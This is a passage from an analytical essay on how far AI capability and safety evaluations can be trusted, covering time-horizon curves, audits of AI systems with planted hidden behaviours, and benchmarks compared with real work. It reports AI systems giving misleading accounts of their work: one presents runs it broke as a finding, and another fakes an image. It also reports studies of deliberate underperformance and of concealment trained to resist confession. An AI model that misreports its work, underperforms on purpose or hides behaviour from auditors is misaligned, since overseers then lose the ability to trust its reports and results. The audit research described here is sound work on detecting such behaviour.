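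This test is harder than one using ordinary simulated data because the models making the prediction differ from the one that produced the "truth". But the scientists have to leave out models closely related to that one. If Norway's NorESM stands in for the Earth, including the American CESM would make the test too easy because the two share code.

Analysts could do the same with success curves. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and its chance of success halves with every 8 hours of task length, so its true 50% horizon is 8 hours. The analyst doesn't know this and has results only for 30-minute tasks, which the system passes 95.8% of the time, and 2-hour tasks, which it passes 84.1% of the time. A logistic curve through those two points gives a horizon of 9.8 hours, which is 23% too long.

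If the logistic curve is instead the true one, with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1, the system passes 80% of 2-hour tasks. An analyst who assumes a constant chance of failure per minute then estimates a horizon of 6.2 hours, which is 22% too short. An analyst who doesn't know which of these curves is right can therefore reasonably allow for an error of about a fifth in either direction. Choosing the wrong curve affects the 80% horizon much less. In the first case, the logistic curve estimates that horizon to within two minutes, because it is close to the lengths of tasks the analyst has results for.

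If none of the candidates resembles reality, the test is falsely reassuring. Both curves above decline smoothly. If AI systems' success rate collapsed on tasks longer than a week, perhaps because the systems lost track of the goal, neither curve would show the collapse, and treating each curve in turn as the truth would not reveal it.

### Systems with a planted secret

Simulated data can test the statistical methods but not the evaluators, so researchers train real AI systems to hide something and see whether the evaluators can find it.

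In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked systems, which they had trained to do badly on a task unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers measure a system's real ability, so they could check how much of it standard elicitation methods brought out without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations often brought out all of it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The red team built five AI systems, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. Each sandbagging system had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had 160 person-hours to work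 out which systems were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the systems' internal activity, but it could not train them.

The blue team classified one of the five systems correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identified all three honest systems as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the systems on up to 16 worked examples, it classified two of the five correctly, still slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

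The results are better for estimating capability than that score suggests. Training on a single correct example from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest systems too, so the blue team could not use improvement to tell which systems had been sandbagging. But an evaluator estimating capability doesn't need to know why a system did badly before, and improvement in an honest system also closes part of the elicitation gap.

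However, the training reliably removed the sandbagging only when the examples came from the same test, and evaluators cannot write a correct example of something nobody knows how to do, such as making a new kind of weapon. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked systems may be easier to unlock than a system that underperforms for its own reasons. They had one blue team and ten systems, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to calculate a detection rate. Even catching both of two sandbagging systems would establish with 95% confidence only that a method's detection rate is above about 22%, since 0.22² is about 0.05.

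A larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), planted behaviours in 56 AI systems and trained the systems not to confess. The 14 behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each system and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always use ordinary chat, and most versions of the experiment gave it one extra tool.

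| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Altering the system's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the system's replies, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the system write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the system continue raw text, with many prompts | 58.0% |

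The last three tools used a second AI system to write a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained a system on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The tools helped much less when the system was trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when it was then trained not to confess using the stronger of two methods. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour is more like one that arises by accident, so the 58% is hard to apply to a real system.

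If it did apply, an evaluator could use it to interpret a clean audit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is hiding something, and the audit finds such secrets 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that the system is hiding something after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

With ordinary chat alone, which succeeded 35.5% of the time, it would be 6.7%. Either way, the audit reduces doubt much less than people might expect. False alarms would make the audit less informative still, but AuditBench does not measure them because every system in it has a hidden behavior.

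### How past intervals held up

Later measurements sometimes show whether earlier scientists were as accurate as they thought. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and settled on 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 kilometres per second higher, so his error was about four times his stated uncertainty. Several measurements from the preceding years had agreed closely, but all were too low.

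Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1986 that this was part of a pattern. They compared old measurements and recommended values of physical constants with later, better ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. They noted that psychologists find the same overconfidence in people asked to give ranges for uncertain quantities. Judging the size of an unknown systematic error takes guesswork even in physics, where the instruments are good and the quantity certainly exists.

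Evaluators can use a record like this to correct new intervals. If a method's 95% intervals have contained the later value only 70% of the time, and the errors are roughly normal, the true spread is about 1.9 times the stated one (1.96 ÷ 1.04), so new intervals should be 1.9 times as wide.

AI evaluators have a short record and no final value to compare it with. Most of the horizons that METR revised in January 2026 stayed inside their old intervals, but this provides limited reassurance because the new estimates also have errors. If two estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of either one, so only about 83% of new estimates should fall inside an old 95% interval, or about 12 of METR's 14 systems. The overlap between the two collections should raise that number.

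The comparison also can't reveal an error that affected both sets of estimates, such as one caused by consistently slow contractors. Measurements of the speed of light before 1941 show that shared errors can go unnoticed.

### When two measures agree

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence if they have different weaknesses, as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon seem to. Their methods differ, yet a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Both also began to rise faster in 2024, which looks like independent confirmation that AI progress sped up.

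But both could be distorted in the same way. In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning systems, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time. Because the index puts all benchmarks on one scale, adding these tests gives more weight to the skills that the new systems had just gained. Part of the faster rise may therefore come from the change in tests.

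METR's collection could produce a similar effect. Its shortest tasks consist of a single step, while the longer ones require getting many steps right in a row. If a system's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 percentage points on single-step tasks but by 25 points on ten-step tasks, from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore have started to look faster as the best systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

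A real acceleration would fit the same data as this alternative explanation. WeirdML, a single benchmark that the many new tests did not affect, showed no such change of pace, which is some evidence for the alternative. A measure that keeps the same tasks throughout the period would be more informative than another index that keeps adding new ones. Analysts also need to check that the measures are separate. Several recent time horizons were converted from the index rather than measured by tests, so they are bound to agree with it.

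### Comparison with real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its AI agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real assignments from OpenAI researchers, so they are a useful check on benchmarks. A logistic curve through the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from the long-run trend in METR's data. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, but it lies well outside the two bands, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

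OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve AI to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and raised the share of monitoring from 30% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories between August and October, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building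 research infrastructure.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing the tasks itself. It gave six AI systems 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the work by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

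Automatic grading could easily miss one of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI systems and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those systems.

The choice of tasks still affects the result. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that work. If evaluators keep removing the tasks that AI systems can do, the average score will stay low however much the systems improve. A record of the removed tasks would solve this.

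The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects for which clients had paid a combined $144,000. The evaluators could test Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the model matched or beat the professional's work on 16.1% of those it was tested on. The best system eight months earlier had scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5's rate across all 240 projects would be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22, and about 24% if it had succeeded at all of them.

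The researchers also tried using AI systems as judges. The judges ranked the contestants in the right order but gave some of them scores two and a half to three times too high. Errors that large would make the scores useless for judging a safety margin. In one case, GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture of a building with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the flawed 3D design.

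### Are the horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons based on benchmarks are about 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible assignments and faulty tools. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the longest 80% horizon from METR itself on the chart that Naam uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Even that measured figure is 15 times 16 minutes, so extrapolation can explain only part of the gap.

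A larger part of the gaps could come from a difference in how hours are counted. METR counts the time a newcomer to the project would need, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their projects well. Naam notes that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, so a task that METR rates at 160 minutes might count as 16 minutes at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gaps would be 3.3 and 4.1.

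The gap also depends on the success rate. METR's latest tests put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. That is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from the rough curve through OpenAI's figures. Dividing the 40 hours by ten to correct for experience leaves 4 hours, which is less than twice as long as the curve's figure. Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of a task to hand over at work, but the case that the benchmarks have misjudged ability by a factor of 33 is much weaker. Anyone setting a safety threshold in hours should state whose hours they mean, because a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours could take an expert 4.

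METR agrees with much of the criticism. In its note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says a 50% horizon of some length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between an AI system's success and the price of the job, although more expensive jobs should take longer. METR's researcher could not explain this.

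Automatic grading is another source of error. METR's note says that avoiding any overestimate would essentially require more realistic tasks than developers have, because developers also train AI systems on automatically graded tasks. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and METR's tasks at the time included no conversation with a person. A three-year horizon could therefore mean doing a job alone or with regular advice from a manager.

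Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace skilled workers. METR's original paper scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble real work, and no AI system passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also objects to the human timings, which came from about three people per task, mostly recruited through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify, 11 had published solutions and another 10 had published tasks, so AI systems might have seen them in training.

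Some of these objections are stronger than others. METR also paid bonuses for speed, including one for the fastest time, which reduces the incentive to work slowly. Unrepresentative workers are a bigger problem for the level of the horizons than for the trend. In Barry's reanalysis, leaving out public tasks made little difference for most systems, though answers to some of the remaining tasks could still be online. The 30% figure is for AI systems from early 2025 or before, so it no longer describes current ability. The objection about messy work has held up best, because Epoch AI's tests in late 2026 found the same weakness on open-ended tasks.

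### Why safety is harder to check

Completing a 40-hour task once shows that an AI system can do it, but no single result shows that a system is safe, because safety depends on everything the system will do, including in situations that nobody has tested.

An auditor's success at finding planted flaws is a poor guide to whether they would find rare ones. In AuditBench, ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours such as flattery, which appear in many replies. If a system does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who held 200 conversations with it would have only a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. More test conversations would not necessarily solve the problem, because a system that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

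Comparing estimates with real outcomes is the best check on capability, but it too works badly for safety because people take precautions. Suppose an evaluator thinks an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If anyone could use it freely, a dangerous system would cause an average of two serious incidents a year, and a harmless one would cause none. The evaluator then watches for a year and sees no incidents.

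| Safeguards | Chance of no incidents if the system is dangerous | Chance that it is dangerous after a year without incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% |
| Safeguards that stop 95% of incidents | 90% | 48% |

A year without incidents is good evidence that a system is harmless if it ran without safeguards, but almost no evidence if it ran with them. With safeguards, the result fits both the view that the danger was exaggerated and the view that the danger was real and the safeguards worked. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they forecast many deaths and the government closes schools in response, because nobody can observe how many people would have died with the schools open.

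Removing the safeguards to find out would be reckless, but developers can recover some of the lost information by recording what the safeguards stop. If the safeguards block 95% of attempts, there will be about 19 blocked attempts for each one that gets through. Someone still has to judge whether a blocked attempt would have caused harm, and the record will not include attempts that the safeguards missed.
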